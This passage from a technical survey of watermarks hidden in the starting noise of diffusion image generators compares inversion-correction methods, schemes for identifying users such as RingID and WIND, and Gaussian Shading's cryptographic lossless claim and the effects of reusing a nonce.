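### Reducing the prompt and step errors

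A provider controls generation, so it can make its pictures easier to invert. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoSDA*, do this with compensated sampling. At each step the sampler first computes a provisional next latent in the usual way:

x̄_{t−1} = γ_t x_t + φ_t ε_guided(x_t).

It then runs the network on this latent with an empty prompt, much as the detector will later do, and mixes the result into the actual step:

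x_{t−1} = γ_t x_t + φ_t [p ε_guided(x_t) + (1 − p) ε(x̄_{t−1}, ∅)].

When p = 1, this is ordinary DDIM. If the provisional latent is close to the final one, the detector's error at each step falls to about p times its former size. Fang and colleagues chose p = 0.8 because lower values started to degrade the images.

The method resembles lowering the guidance. If the prediction for the empty prompt barely changes between steps, mixing in 20% of it is nearly the same as multiplying w by 0.8, which turns a guidance strength of 7.5 into 6. The reported CLIP scores are consistent with this. When Fang and colleagues added their method to Gaussian Shading, the scores fell from 0.363 to about 0.360, so the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. A provider might get much of the benefit by lowering the guidance, which would also avoid the extra network run that compensated sampling needs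 at every step.

ROAR leaves generation alone and improves the inverse step. It looks for a latent x*_t that would actually produce x_{t−1} if the sampler ran forwards with an empty prompt:

x_{t−1} = γ_t x*_t + φ_t ε(x*_t, ∅).

In the error formula, this replaces ε(x_{t−1}, ∅) with ε(x*_t, ∅). Wang and colleagues measured that x*_t is much closer to the true x_t than x_{t−1} is. If the network's prediction changes roughly in proportion to such small distances, as they assume, the step term shrinks. The prompt term does not change. In practice, the method starts with the result of DDIM inversion and refines it over 20 iterations to bring the picture regenerated from it closer to the original.

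Exact inversion tries to eliminate the step term. The EDICT method keeps two copies of the latent and updates each with the noise predicted from the other. A program running backwards always has the latent that the network needs as input, so it can undo each update by algebra. The provider must generate its pictures with EDICT's sampler for this to work. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *On Exact Inversion of DPM-Solvers*, keep the ordinary samplers, including the faster DPM-Solver family, and search numerically for the latent that leads to the known one. They report recovering the noise with much lower error and telling watermarks apart much better, even with strong guidance.

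Yang and colleagues found these methods less useful for watermarks on edited pictures. Of the methods they tested, EDICT was the best at rebuilding a picture from its inverted noise, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.3 decibels against 17.3 for DDIM, but it recovered the original noise less accurately than DDIM did. With the wrong prompt, a method can find noise that rebuilds the picture but differs from the noise the provider used, and a watermark detector needs the provider's noise.

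The numerical search can also make detection worse when part of a picture is missing. After random cropping, it lowered Tree-Ring's true-positive rate from 1.000 to 0.571, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the search drifts away from the original noise as it compensates for the missing content. With added Gaussian noise, the search raised the true-positive rate from 0.726 to 0.835.

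### Repairing the damage from edits

Since edits cause the largest errors, several groups train a network to counteract them. Luo and colleagues retrain the encoder so that an edited picture leads back to nearly the same latent as the original. The encoder plays no part in generating pictures from text, so retraining it cannot affect their quality. Training takes little compute because it uses only 200 pictures and never runs the diffusion model backwards. Under the strongest added noise in their tests, the bit accuracy of their own watermark rose from 0.658 to 0.893. Under JPEG compression at quality 10, it rose only from 0.961 to 0.977. They had trained the encoder on these same kinds of edit.

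CoSDA repairs the noise after inversion with a drift alignment network, a small convolutional network that estimates the original noise from the noise recovered from an edited picture. In a test of Gaussian Shading under strong noise, median filtering and JPEG compression, plain inversion gave a bit accuracy of 0.881. Compensated sampling alone raised it to 0.901, drift alignment alone to 0.925, and the two together to 0.941.

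ROAR combines its 20 refinements with a restoration network that has several specialised parts for different kinds of damage. Over nine edits on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised the bit accuracy of Gaussian Shading from 0.894 to 0.989. The largest gains came on blurred and median-filtered pictures, where plain inversion had recovered less than 74% of the bits. This suggests that the restoration network accounts for most of the improvement, because the refinements address only the step term.

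Both papers report a true-positive rate of 1.000 for Tree-Ring on edited pictures. Without the corrections, the rate was about 0.64 in CoSDA's tests and 0.88 in ROAR's, which used milder edits. The perfect scores warrant some caution, partly because Fang and colleagues tested only 50 marked pictures. They also trained the alignment network to output watermarked noise, and a network trained only on marked examples could learn to add traces of the mark to any picture. They set a false-positive rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low to verify by counting false positives. For multi-bit marks, the usual calculation assumes that an unmarked picture matches each message bit with probability one half. A provider would need to run many unmarked pictures through the same network to check whether that still holds.

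### Reading only the signs

Chen and colleagues argue that full inversion is unnecessary for a scheme like Gaussian Shading, whose message depends only on the sign of each noise entry. Their method, OSI (one-step inversion), treats recovery as classification. It encodes the image, then runs a single network once to estimate the probability that each entry is positive.

One method further trains the diffusion model's own encoder and noise predictor on pictures with known starting noise, generated from about 72,000 prompts. Half of the pictures are randomly edited. The training penalises wrong signs in the recovered noise and any difference between the encoded latent and the sampler's original one. An identical network that started from random weights did not learn the task.

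On Stable Diffusion 2.1, OSI uses 1.92 trillion arithmetic operations per picture, compared with 41.3 trillion for 50-step inversion. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, OSI takes 0.06 seconds and the 50-step method takes 1.52. OSI gets 88.4% of the signs right on unedited pictures, compared with 85.6% for the 50-step method, and 73.6% on edited pictures, compared with 66.2%. Most of the gain on edited pictures comes from training on such pictures. The same network trained without them got only 67.3% right.

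The claim that OSI doubles the payload comes from information theory. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability q, the largest share of its capacity that can carry a reliable message is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

On edited pictures, plain inversion gets 33.8% of the signs wrong, which limits the message to about 1,260 bits in the whole latent, or 7.7% of what the signs could carry without errors. OSI gets 26.4% wrong, which raises the limit to about 2,750 bits, or 16.8%. Reaching these limits would take a nearly ideal error-correcting code. With the usual Gaussian Shading layout, in which each bit occupies 64 entries, OSI raises the calculated share only from 1.28% to 1.48%. The provider still recovers the message more reliably, with bit accuracy on edited pictures rising from 0.973 to 0.994.

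### Recovering the noise in one pass

FARI (fast asymmetric robust inversion) also runs the network once, but it returns numerical values for the noise, so it works for Tree-Ring as well as Gaussian Shading. Yang and colleagues developed it after comparing the shapes of the generation and inversion paths. They measured curvature as the angle between two consecutive moves of the latent, divided by the distance covered. Generation curves sharply near the noisy end, where the model is still determining the image's content. Inversion follows a much straighter path there, so it needs fewer steps.

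This is partly because inversion is inaccurate. Outlines of the picture remain in the recovered noise, and Yang and colleagues think these outlines help the network keep a steady direction. They warn that a straighter path is not necessarily more accurate.

FARI covers the whole path with one formula:

x̂_T = sqrt(ᾱ_T) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ᾱ_T) ε_θ(x_0, ∅).

This is the noising formula with predicted noise in place of random noise. Since ᾱ_T is close to 0, the result is almost entirely the network's prediction. An ordinary noise predictor does poorly here because it has to predict the starting noise from a finished image.

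Yang and colleagues therefore train the network to recover the starting noise in a single prediction. They draw Gaussian noise, generate an image from it, apply a random edit, and adjust the network so that its prediction comes closer to the noise they drew. The adjustments are stored in a small add-on to the network, called a LoRA adapter, which the provider switches off when generating images, so image quality stays the same.

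The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 show the separate effects of the steps and the training. The Tree-Ring column gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which Yang and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures.

| Method | Noise error, unedited | Noise error, edited | Gaussian Shading bit accuracy, edited | Tree-Ring true-positive rate, edited |
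|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 50 steps | 0.205 | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| DDIM, 1 step | 0.631 | 0.957 | 0.936 | 0.896 |
| EDICT | 0.266 | 1.046 | 0.959 | 0.946 |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.250 | 1.131 | 0.967 | 0.906 |
| FARI, 1 step | 0.221 | 0.686 | 0.982 | 0.997 |

Cutting DDIM inversion to one step makes detection worse, even though the average noise error on edited pictures stays the same. Tree-Ring's detection rate after random cropping, for example, falls from 1.000 to 0.709. A provider can drop the extra steps only if the network has been trained to work without them.

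Training on edited pictures also matters for FARI. When Yang and colleagues trained it only on unedited pictures, Tree-Ring's rate was 0.919, below its rate with 50-step DDIM. Training on edited pictures is feasible because FARI uses a single step; training through 50 consecutive runs of the network would take far too much memory. FARI also improved recovery under kinds of edits left out of training. Yang and colleagues did not test rotation or rescaling, which they think the watermark's design should handle.

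### What the methods cost

| Method | Changes generation? | Training | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | No | None | Usually 50 network runs |
| CoSDA | Yes | Small alignment network | 10 inversion steps and the alignment network |
| ROAR | No | Restoration network | Inversion, 20 refinements and restoration |
| EDICT | Yes | None | 50 steps |
| Hong and colleagues | No | None | Often more than 150 iterations |
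| OSI | No | 15 hours on eight A100s | One network run |
| FARI | No | About 70 minutes on one A6000 | One network run |

FARI overtook 50-step DDIM after about 20 minutes of training. OSI's training took 120 hours of processor time, roughly a hundred times FARI's total, though on different hardware. Chen and colleagues calculate that OSI saves more computation than its training used after about 39,000 checks. A search engine or social network would reach that number quickly, but a provider that checks pictures only after complaints might never reach it, in which case FARI or plain inversion would take less computation overall. OSI improved Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy more than FARI did, but the two groups used different samplers, so their results are not directly comparable.

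These one-pass methods weaken Google's objection that detection is slow. But each check still requires a full run of a large network, and a provider has to repeat the training for each diffusion model. Like the multi-step inversion it replaces, FARI depends on deterministic sampling.

### Rectified-flow models

In a rectified-flow model, the network predicts v, the direction from picture to noise. Inverting a step from time s to a noisier time t uses

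x_t = x_s + (t − s) v_θ(x_t) ≈ x_s + (t − s) v_θ(x_s).

The approximation is the same as in DDIM inversion, and it would be exact if the path were straight. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (Umrajkar and Singh, 2025) tested Tree-Ring on FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50, both at a guidance strength of 3.5.

On unedited pictures, FLUX's squared error, as a share of the squared size of the noise, was 0.106 without the prompt, compared with 0.132 for Stable Diffusion. Giving the detector the original prompt reduced the error to 0.063 for FLUX but only to 0.128 for Stable Diffusion. Captions that another AI model wrote from the pictures reduced FLUX's error slightly, from 0.106 to 0.096. Tree-Ring's true-positive rate on FLUX was 1.000 at 1% false positives, with or without the prompt.

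By contrast, *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) reports that inverting and then regenerating pictures gave a significantly larger error with Stable Diffusion 3, a rectified-flow model, than with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its models and measure differ from Umrajkar and Singh's, so it is hard to say whether rectified flow makes clean pictures harder to invert in general.

Edited pictures are a much bigger problem. In Umrajkar and Singh's tests on FLUX, the average distance between the key and the recovered Fourier coefficients was 22.8 for unedited marked pictures and 39.4 for unmarked ones. Blurring the marked pictures raised the distance to 37.5, and adding noise raised it to 38.7. The threshold for 1% false positives on unedited pictures was 36.95, so the average blurred or noisy picture would count as unmarked. Having the original prompt no longer helped with these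 edited pictures.

Umrajkar and Singh blame the model's design, in particular a training method that they say favours straight paths over invertibility. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that FLUX was easier to invert than Stable Diffusion on unedited images. Sensitivity to damage seems the more likely cause.

Yang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another rectified-flow model, support this. With ordinary 20-step inversion, Tree-Ring's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives was 0.958 on unedited pictures, but it averaged 0.161 on edited ones and was 0.020 after JPEG compression. FARI raised the average to 0.978 and the rate after JPEG compression to 0.994. The edited pictures must still have contained the information about the key, since one run of a trained network could recover it.

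## Telling many models and users apart

Inversion only estimates the starting noise. The estimate is usually accurate enough to show whether a picture carries one particular key. Identifying which of many users generated the picture requires a more accurate estimate, because the recovered pattern must be closer to the right key than to any of the thousands of others.

### False matches over many keys

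Suppose an unmarked picture has one chance in a million of matching any given key, and the provider tries 100,000 keys. The chances add up to at most 100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1, so up to 10% of unmarked pictures would match somebody's key. If the matches are independent, the exact figure is slightly lower:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095.

If each key has a false-positive rate of f, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least one of N independent keys is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f while that product is small. The 1% rate common in tests of Tree-Ring would be far too high with many keys, because 63% of unmarked pictures would match at least one of 100 independent keys.

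The provider can compensate with a stricter threshold for each key. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) calculates this threshold for a scheme that puts a 48-bit signature into each user's copy of the decoder. The detector reads 48 bits from a picture and counts how many match each user's signature. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, requiring 41 matches keeps the false-positive rate below one in a million for a single user. Keeping the overall rate below that level takes 44 matches for 1,000 users and, by the same formula, 47 for a million, which leaves room for one wrong bit.

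A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine matches. With 100,000 users, Fernandez and colleagues identified the right user for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed. Every failure in these tests was a picture matched to no user, rather than to the wrong one.

The coin-toss assumption did not hold at first. On unmarked pictures, the detector's bits were correlated and strongly biased, so a correction had to be added. Without it, a user whose signature resembled the detector's usual output would have received far more than a fair share of the false matches.

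Telling N users apart takes at least log₂ N bits, about 17 for 100,000 users and 20 for a million. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for text: the length needed to identify one of N users grows with log N, so a passage can be long enough to prove that a machine wrote it but too short to identify the user. Twenty bits is small compared with the 16,384 entries in Stable Diffusion's starting noise, but Tree-Ring has too little capacity for that many users because its ring key has only about ten separate values.

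### Why Tree-Ring's keys are hard to tell apart

*RingID* (Ci, Yang and colleagues, 2024) marked each picture with one of a fixed set of Tree-Ring keys and had the detector choose the nearest key. With 32 keys, the detector identified the right one for 79% of unedited pictures but only 2% of pictures rotated by 75 degrees, no better than guessing. With a single key, however, the same kind of detector separated rotated marked pictures from unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.935.

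They trace much of this discrepancy to Tree-Ring discarding the imaginary parts, which halves the expected squared size of each coefficient in the key region. Every marked picture therefore starts from noise that is unusually weak in that region, whichever key it carries.

Weakened coefficients are typically closer to any key, even if the pattern has been completely lost. Let V be the usual variance of a coefficient. An unmarked coefficient and an unrelated key value each have variance V, so their difference has variance 2V. A weakened coefficient has variance V/2, so its difference from an unrelated key value has variance 1.5V. The typical distance is therefore sqrt(1.5/2) = sqrt(3)/2 times as large, or about 13% smaller.

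Ci and colleagues measured the effect by weakening the coefficients recovered from unmarked pictures by the same amount and repeating the detection test (*RingID*, supplementary material). The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.728 on rotated pictures and from 0.961 to 0.746 on cropped and rescaled ones, but hardly changed for JPEG compression, blur, added noise or brightness changes. The accidental weakness therefore accounts for about half of Tree-Ring's margin over guessing on rotated pictures, and probably explains part of the resistance to rotation that Wen and colleagues found curious.

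Another test replaced the fixed pattern with fresh random values in the key region for each picture. A detector that measured only how weak the region was reached an average AUC of 0.901, close to the 0.918 for Tree-Ring's own random key. Because every key weakens the region, this weakness can reveal that a picture is marked but can't help identify the user.

The ring pattern is poor at telling keys apart. Its values are Gaussian draws, so two keys often have similar values on several rings. Much of the pattern's strength in the noise array lies in the four corners, which rotation cuts off. Cropping and rescaling a picture moves the rings to different radii, so the detector compares them with the wrong values.

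### RingID: keys that lie further apart

RingID gives each ring one of two values, +64 or −64, so any two keys differ by 128 on at least one ring. These values match the scale of ordinary coefficients in this layer, which have a standard deviation of 64. Eleven rings give 2¹¹ = 2,048 keys. Ci and colleagues write the values only into the real parts and centre the rings exactly, which preserves the whole pattern when the program discards the imaginary parts. They also move the pattern from the corners of the noise array to its middle and draw rounder rings.

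The scheme marks two of the latent's four channels. One carries the rings, which withstand rotation, and the other carries a random Gaussian key, which withstands added noise better. For each candidate key, the detector computes the distance in both channels, adjusts for scale and keeps the smaller distance. A key can therefore still be matched when an edit damages only one of the channels.

The table gives the share of marked pictures for which the detector chose the right key. The last column averages over unedited pictures and six edits.

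| Scheme | Keys | Unedited | Rotated | Cropped and rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 32 | 79% | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| | 128 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| | 2,048 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| RingID | 32 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 93% |
| | 128 | 100% | 98% | 28% | 88% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 86% | 8% | 82% |

RingID's second layer, the random key, contributes less than the spacing of the keys. With 2,048 keys, removing the random key lowers RingID's average from 82% to 74%, mainly because it does worse on noisy and brightened pictures. Going back to Gaussian ring values lowers the average to 43%.

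Ci and colleagues tested RingID with up to 32,768 keys and found that accuracy falls by a roughly constant amount each time the number of keys doubles. More keys require more rings, and too many rings reduce robustness and picture quality. Spreading the rings over several layers made identification worse and often left visible rings in the pictures. Ci and colleagues report an FID of 26.13 with the rings on one layer, close to Tree-Ring's 25.93. However, Lee and Cho still found ring-like artefacts in RingID's pictures.

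All the published accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pictures per condition. A score of 100% on so few pictures is consistent with a true rate of 97%. The test also assumes that every picture is marked. A detector that always picks the nearest key will match an unmarked photograph to a user too, so a provider would still need a threshold that accounts for the total number of keys.

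### WIND: the whole noise as the key

WIND uses the entire starting noise as its key. Arabi, Feuer and colleagues introduced it in *Hidden in the Noise*. The provider chooses a number of noises N, a number of groups M and a long secret called a salt, then generates each picture as follows:

1. Pick an index i at random from the N available.
2. Apply a cryptographic hash function to i and the salt. The result is a seed that nobody can predict without the salt.
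3. Give the seed to a random-number generator and draw the starting noise z_i.
4. Find the group number, which is the remainder when i is divided by M, and write that group's RingID pattern into the noise.
5. Run the sampler as usual.

The detector inverts the picture and finds the closest group pattern. It removes that pattern and compares what remains with the roughly N/M noises in the group, redrawing each one from its index and the salt. The measure is cosine similarity:

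s = Σ a_j b_j / (sqrt(Σ a_j²) × sqrt(Σ b_j²)).

It is 1 for arrays that are proportional to each other and close to 0 for unrelated ones. (The tests used straight-line distance, which gives almost the same ranking because all the noises have nearly the same overall size.)

For unrelated arrays of 16,384 Gaussian entries, the similarity has a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(16,384), or about 0.008. The highest of 100,000 such similarities would typically be about 0.034. Arabi and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.888 between the true and recovered noise for unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The correct noise can therefore still have a higher similarity than unrelated noise after an edit removes most of the match.

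Unlike Tree-Ring's p-value, this calculation doesn't require that inverting unmarked pictures gives Gaussian noise. The provider draws the noises at random, so their similarity to any fixed array is close to zero.

Arabi and colleagues tested 100,000 noises. The fast version of the detector searches only the group it has identified, while the full version can search all the groups.

| Version | Groups | Noises per group | Unedited | Rotated | Cropped and rescaled | Average |
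|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 128 | About 780 | 100% | 78% | 47% | 89% |
| Fast | 2,048 | About 50 | 100% | 87% | 6% | 81% |
| Full | 128 | About 780 | 100% | 78% | 85% | 95% |
| Full | 2,048 | About 50 | 100% | 88% | 93% | 97% |

The fast version's weak point is its group pattern. Cropping and rescaling damage the pattern as they damage RingID's keys, and the detector then searches the wrong group. The full version can still find the noise. Both versions try rotations at two-degree intervals and a range of crops, and this search accounts for much of their resistance to these edits. The RingID tests had no such search, and a random key alone identified none of the rotated pictures.

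These figures again cover only marked pictures, and the full version picks the closest noise without applying a threshold. The paper's separate detection figures are hard to interpret. The paper reports an AUC of 0.971 and a true-positive rate of 1.000 at 1% false positives, but that true-positive rate implies an AUC of at least 0.99, so the two figures can't describe the same test.

By the calculation above, a similarity threshold of about 0.05 would be enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million over 100,000 noises, but Arabi and colleagues propose 0.5. They tried to forge the mark by recovering the noise with a public model and generating a new picture from it. These forgeries had an average similarity of 0.166, so a threshold of 0.05 would accept most of them. However, a threshold of 0.5 would reject some genuine pictures after heavy editing.

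### What the search costs

Searching 100,000 noises adds little time to a check. With 32 groups, WIND took 22 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 20 for Tree-Ring, so inversion accounts for most of the time. Even a full search needs only about 1.6 billion multiplications for each rotation or crop that the detector tries, a tiny fraction of the work of a 50-step inversion. At this scale, the group patterns save little time, and they are the only part of WIND that changes the distribution of the noise. A provider with enough computing power for the full search could leave them out.

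Groups become useful when every picture has its own noise. If a provider generates more than N pictures, it has to reuse noises, and the same prompt with the same noise gives the same picture twice. Avoiding this for ten billion pictures would take ten billion noises, and searching them all would take several times as much computation as the inversion. Arabi and colleagues point to approximate search methods that take time proportional to log N, but these need additional memory.

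The number of users a provider can tell apart is limited by how many noises it can search, which is a tiny fraction of those that are distinguishable. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026), which also gives each user a private noise array, estimates that Stable Diffusion's latent has room for about 10¹⁹¹¹ users before a collision becomes likely.

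WIND's index identifies a noise, so the provider has to connect that index to a user. The provider can reserve a block of indices for each account or log which account received which index.

### Keys compared with messages

With a multi-bit scheme, the detector recovers a string of bits from one inversion and can compare it with the stored messages. A million 256-bit messages take up 32 megabytes, whereas a million stored WIND noises would take up about 66 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. WIND can avoid that storage by redrawing the noises from the salt, but each check then requires more computation.

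| | RingID | WIND | 256-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test | 32,768 keys | 100,000 noises | 1,000,000 messages |
| What the provider keeps | A key for each user | One salt, and a link from indices to users | One secret key and a message for each user |
| Lookup after inversion | Compare two layers with every key | Compare the whole noise with one group or all N | Count matching bits against every message |

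Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the test with a million messages in *Gaussian Shading*. They simulated 1,000 users who generated ten pictures each, and filled the rest of the register with users who had generated nothing. At an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, tracing was almost perfect for seven of the nine edits, and 95.5% accurate for changes in brightness. The length of the message explains much of this accuracy. By the formula for Stable Signature, a 256-bit message needs about 167 matching bits for one user and 184 for a million, so 72 bits can be wrong even with a million users.

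A shorter message can also serve a million users if the provider accepts more false matches. *CLaW* (2026), a latent watermark with 48-bit messages, requires 44 matching bits. With a million registered users, it traced 98.5% of pictures correctly and wrongly matched 0.05% of unmarked pictures to a user, reasonably close to the 0.08% or so that the coin-toss formula predicts. That rate amounts to 500 false matches for every million unmarked pictures checked.

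*MaXsive* (2025) found that with 4,096 users, keys often collided in Tree-Ring and RingID, while Gaussian Shading identified users notably better. RingID's collisions are partly due to the settings, because eleven rings give only 2,048 patterns and some users would have to share one.

*SERUM* (2026) combines keys to identify users, much as a message would. The provider creates m noise patterns, assigns each user a different set of k patterns, and trains a small detector for each pattern. With 100 patterns and three per user, 100 detectors can serve 161,700 users. But two users may share two of their three patterns, and telling them apart then depends on a single detector.

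Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, argue that a provider should keep one secret key and give each user a message. If every user had a separate key, they argue, the provider wouldn't know which one to use on a picture of unknown origin, making attribution "difficult if not impossible". That seems too strong for WIND, which finds the right noise by trying every candidate. The objection is more persuasive for schemes that already carry a message, where a wrong key returns random-looking bits and the provider would have to test every combination of key and message.

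### Naming a model instead of a user

A provider has far fewer models than users, so false matches are less of a problem. With 50 models and a false-match rate of one in a million per key, at most 0.005% of unmarked pictures would match any model's key. Tree-Ring's small supply of keys might be enough for a few models if nobody edited the pictures, but RingID would be much safer.

Checking each candidate model takes more computation than checking each candidate user. All users of one model share the same inversion, so the detector can run the network once and compare the result with every user's key. Different models generally need different inversions, so a provider with 50 unrelated models might have to invert each image 50 times. This is part of Google's objection to marking images during generation.

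A watermark can identify both the model's provider and the user who generated the image. Gesny and Giboulot describe an arrangement in which an outside body issues a secret key to each provider, and the provider gives each user a message under that key. The key identifies the provider, and the message identifies the user's account. A scheme can also use one fixed message for the whole model, as *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) does for plain detection. The detector then makes a single comparison, so its false-positive rate doesn't grow with the number of users.

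Issuing patterns centrally keeps providers from accidentally using the same one. If companies running the same open model each picked one of RingID's 2,048 ring patterns at random, the chance that two shared a pattern would pass 50% at 54 companies.

With Stable Signature, the provider can give each customer a separate copy of the model with its own signature, so identifying the copy also identifies the customer. Each copy takes about a minute of retraining on one graphics processor. A starting-noise watermark can't identify customers who run the model themselves.

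## Messages hidden in noise that stays Gaussian

Tree-Ring and RingID overwrite part of the starting noise with a pattern. Gaussian Shading and its successors use a message to choose the starting noise, while trying to keep the noise's usual Gaussian distribution. The strongest claim for these schemes is that no practical test can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key. Whether that is true depends largely on how the provider manages its keys.

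### Choosing among equally likely noises

A Tree-Ring key fixes the same low frequencies in every starting noise, so the model uses only a small share of the possible noises and its pictures vary less than usual. In *T2SMark*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 8,000 Tree-Ring pictures and 8,000 unmarked ones. It sorted new pictures correctly 97% of the time without the key.

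Noise can carry a message and still take its full range of values. A draw from a standard normal distribution is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the provider tosses a fair coin for each entry of the noise, and draws a positive value for heads and a negative one for tails. The noise still follows the normal distribution exactly. If the provider replaces the coin with message bits that look like coin tosses, the signs carry the message and the noise keeps its distribution.

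The same argument works with more than two regions. Divide the normal curve f(z) into 2^v intervals of equal probability, and let v bits choose one of them. Within the chosen interval the density is 2^v f(z), and each interval comes up with probability 2^(−v), so the overall density is

2^(−v) × 2^v f(z) = f(z).

This holds only if the bits make every interval equally likely. The whole array is ordinary noise only if the intervals for different entries are also chosen independently. An account number repeated across the array meets neither condition, so the provider has to encrypt it first.

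### Gaussian Shading

Yang, Zeng and colleagues mark a picture in four steps:

1. Repeat the message until it fills the latent. In their main setting, a 256-bit message forms a block of 4 by 8 by 8 bits, and 64 copies of the block fill the 4-by-64-by-64 latent.
2. Encrypt the copies. A stream cipher called ChaCha20 turns a secret key and a nonce (a number meant for one use only) into a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the program flips the message bit.
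3. Draw each noise value as z = ppf((u + i)/2^v). Here i is the number that the encrypted bits spell out, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and ppf(q) is the value below which a share q of normal draws fall.
4. Generate the picture from this noise in the usual way.

To read the message, the detector inverts the picture and computes i = floor(2^v cdf(z)) for each entry, where cdf is the inverse of ppf. It then flips the bits back with the same keystream and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit.

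With v = 1, an encrypted bit of 1 and u = 0.4, the formula gives z = ppf(1.4/2) = ppf(0.7) ≈ 0.52. An encrypted bit of 0 with the same u gives ppf(0.2) ≈ −0.84. If inversion returns 0.10 instead of 0.52, then cdf(0.10) is 0.54, twice that is 1.08, and the detector still reads a 1. If it returns −0.05, the doubled value is 0.96, and the detector reads a 0.

With v = 1, the detector needs only the signs of the recovered values. *RAIN* (2026) notes that extraction therefore succeeds if enough of them stay on the correct side of zero. A stream cipher suits this because an error in one encrypted bit damages only that bit after decryption. Yang, Zeng and colleagues settled on v = 1. Larger values would store more bits per entry, but the intervals would be narrower and easier to confuse.

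### When the vote fails

Suppose that each of the 64 copies comes back right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. On average 44.8 copies are right, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The chance that no more than half are right is

Σ_{j=0}^{32} C(64, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(64−j) ≈ 0.0006,

where C(64, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of 64. This counts a tie as a failure. Gaussian Shading reads a tie as 0, so a tie loses only message bits that are 1, and a bit of 0 fails with probability 0.00025. A 256-bit message with equal numbers of ones and zeros would contain at least one error about 11% of the time. That is harmless when the provider is looking for the closest match in a register of users, but it matters if every bit has to be right.

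Real errors are not independent. Chen and colleagues found that inversion gets about 86% of the signs right on unedited pictures at the usual guidance strength. If errors were independent at that rate, a vote would almost never fail. Yet Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Gaussian Shannon*, recovered all 256 bits from only 98.9% of unedited Gaussian Shading pictures. Inversion evidently recovers the noise much less accurately for some pictures than it does on average.

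Storing fewer copies of the message leaves room for a longer one. On unedited pictures, Yang, Zeng and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 0.9999 for 256 bits, 0.9985 for 1,024 bits with 16 copies each, and 0.941 for 4,096 bits with four copies each. Lengthening the message reduces accuracy more on edited pictures.

### What the lossless proof covers

Yang, Zeng and colleagues call their scheme "performance-lossless" and prove it by contradiction. If an efficient program could tell marked pictures from ordinary ones noticeably more often than by guessing, an attacker could use a string of bits to sample the noise, denoise it, decode the latent into a picture and run the program on that picture. Because these steps are also efficient, the attacker could distinguish ChaCha20's output from truly random bits, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in practice.

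The proof covers every efficient test, including measures of picture quality not yet invented, provided that the cipher is secure, the key stays secret and the provider leaves the rest of the generating process alone. Its main weakness is that it compares a single marked picture with a single unmarked one. Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that the proof therefore applies only if no user generates more than one picture.

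They extend it with a standard definition from cryptography. An attacker may first request many marked pictures, choosing the message and nonce for each. The attacker then receives one more picture and has to decide whether it carries a mark. If every picture has a new nonce, the attacker can do no better than guess, even if the key stays the same, again assuming that ChaCha20 is secure.

If a nonce repeats, the attacker wins easily. The same message, key and nonce give the same encrypted bits, so the starting noise of the two pictures has identical signs in all 16,384 positions. The attacker inverts both pictures, perhaps with a similar public model, and compares the signs. If inversion gets 86% of the signs right in each picture, the recovered signs agree in about 76% of positions. For unrelated pictures they would agree in 50%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points.

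### Reusing a nonce makes pictures more alike

With a repeated nonce, only the sizes of the noise values vary from picture to picture. The correlation between two such noises is 2/π, or about 0.64, compared with 0 for independent ones. Since the starting noise influences the layout, a user who requests several pictures from one prompt gets similar ones. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) shows a set of pictures of a rose breaking through ice, with the flower always in the same place.

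Researchers measure this variety with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. A higher average over pictures from the same prompt means more variety. Thietke and colleagues measured 0.630 without a watermark, 0.627 with a new nonce for each picture and 0.547 with a single nonce. A single nonce also raised the FID from 66.7 to 69.0.

Later tests with a fixed key also found a loss of variety. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, variety fell from 0.707 to 0.645 in the T2SMark paper and from 0.709 to 0.632 in *ShapeMark* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell from 0.611 to 0.518 in the T2SMark paper, whose classifier recognised fixed-key Gaussian Shading pictures 99% of the time.

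These results explain why papers that ran Gaussian Shading in different ways disagree about whether it harms image quality. Its designers found no significant change in FID, but their released program draws a new key and nonce for every picture. Gunn and colleagues used one key for all pictures and found that FID rose from 63.5 to 69.9 on one set of prompts.

### The cost of a fresh nonce

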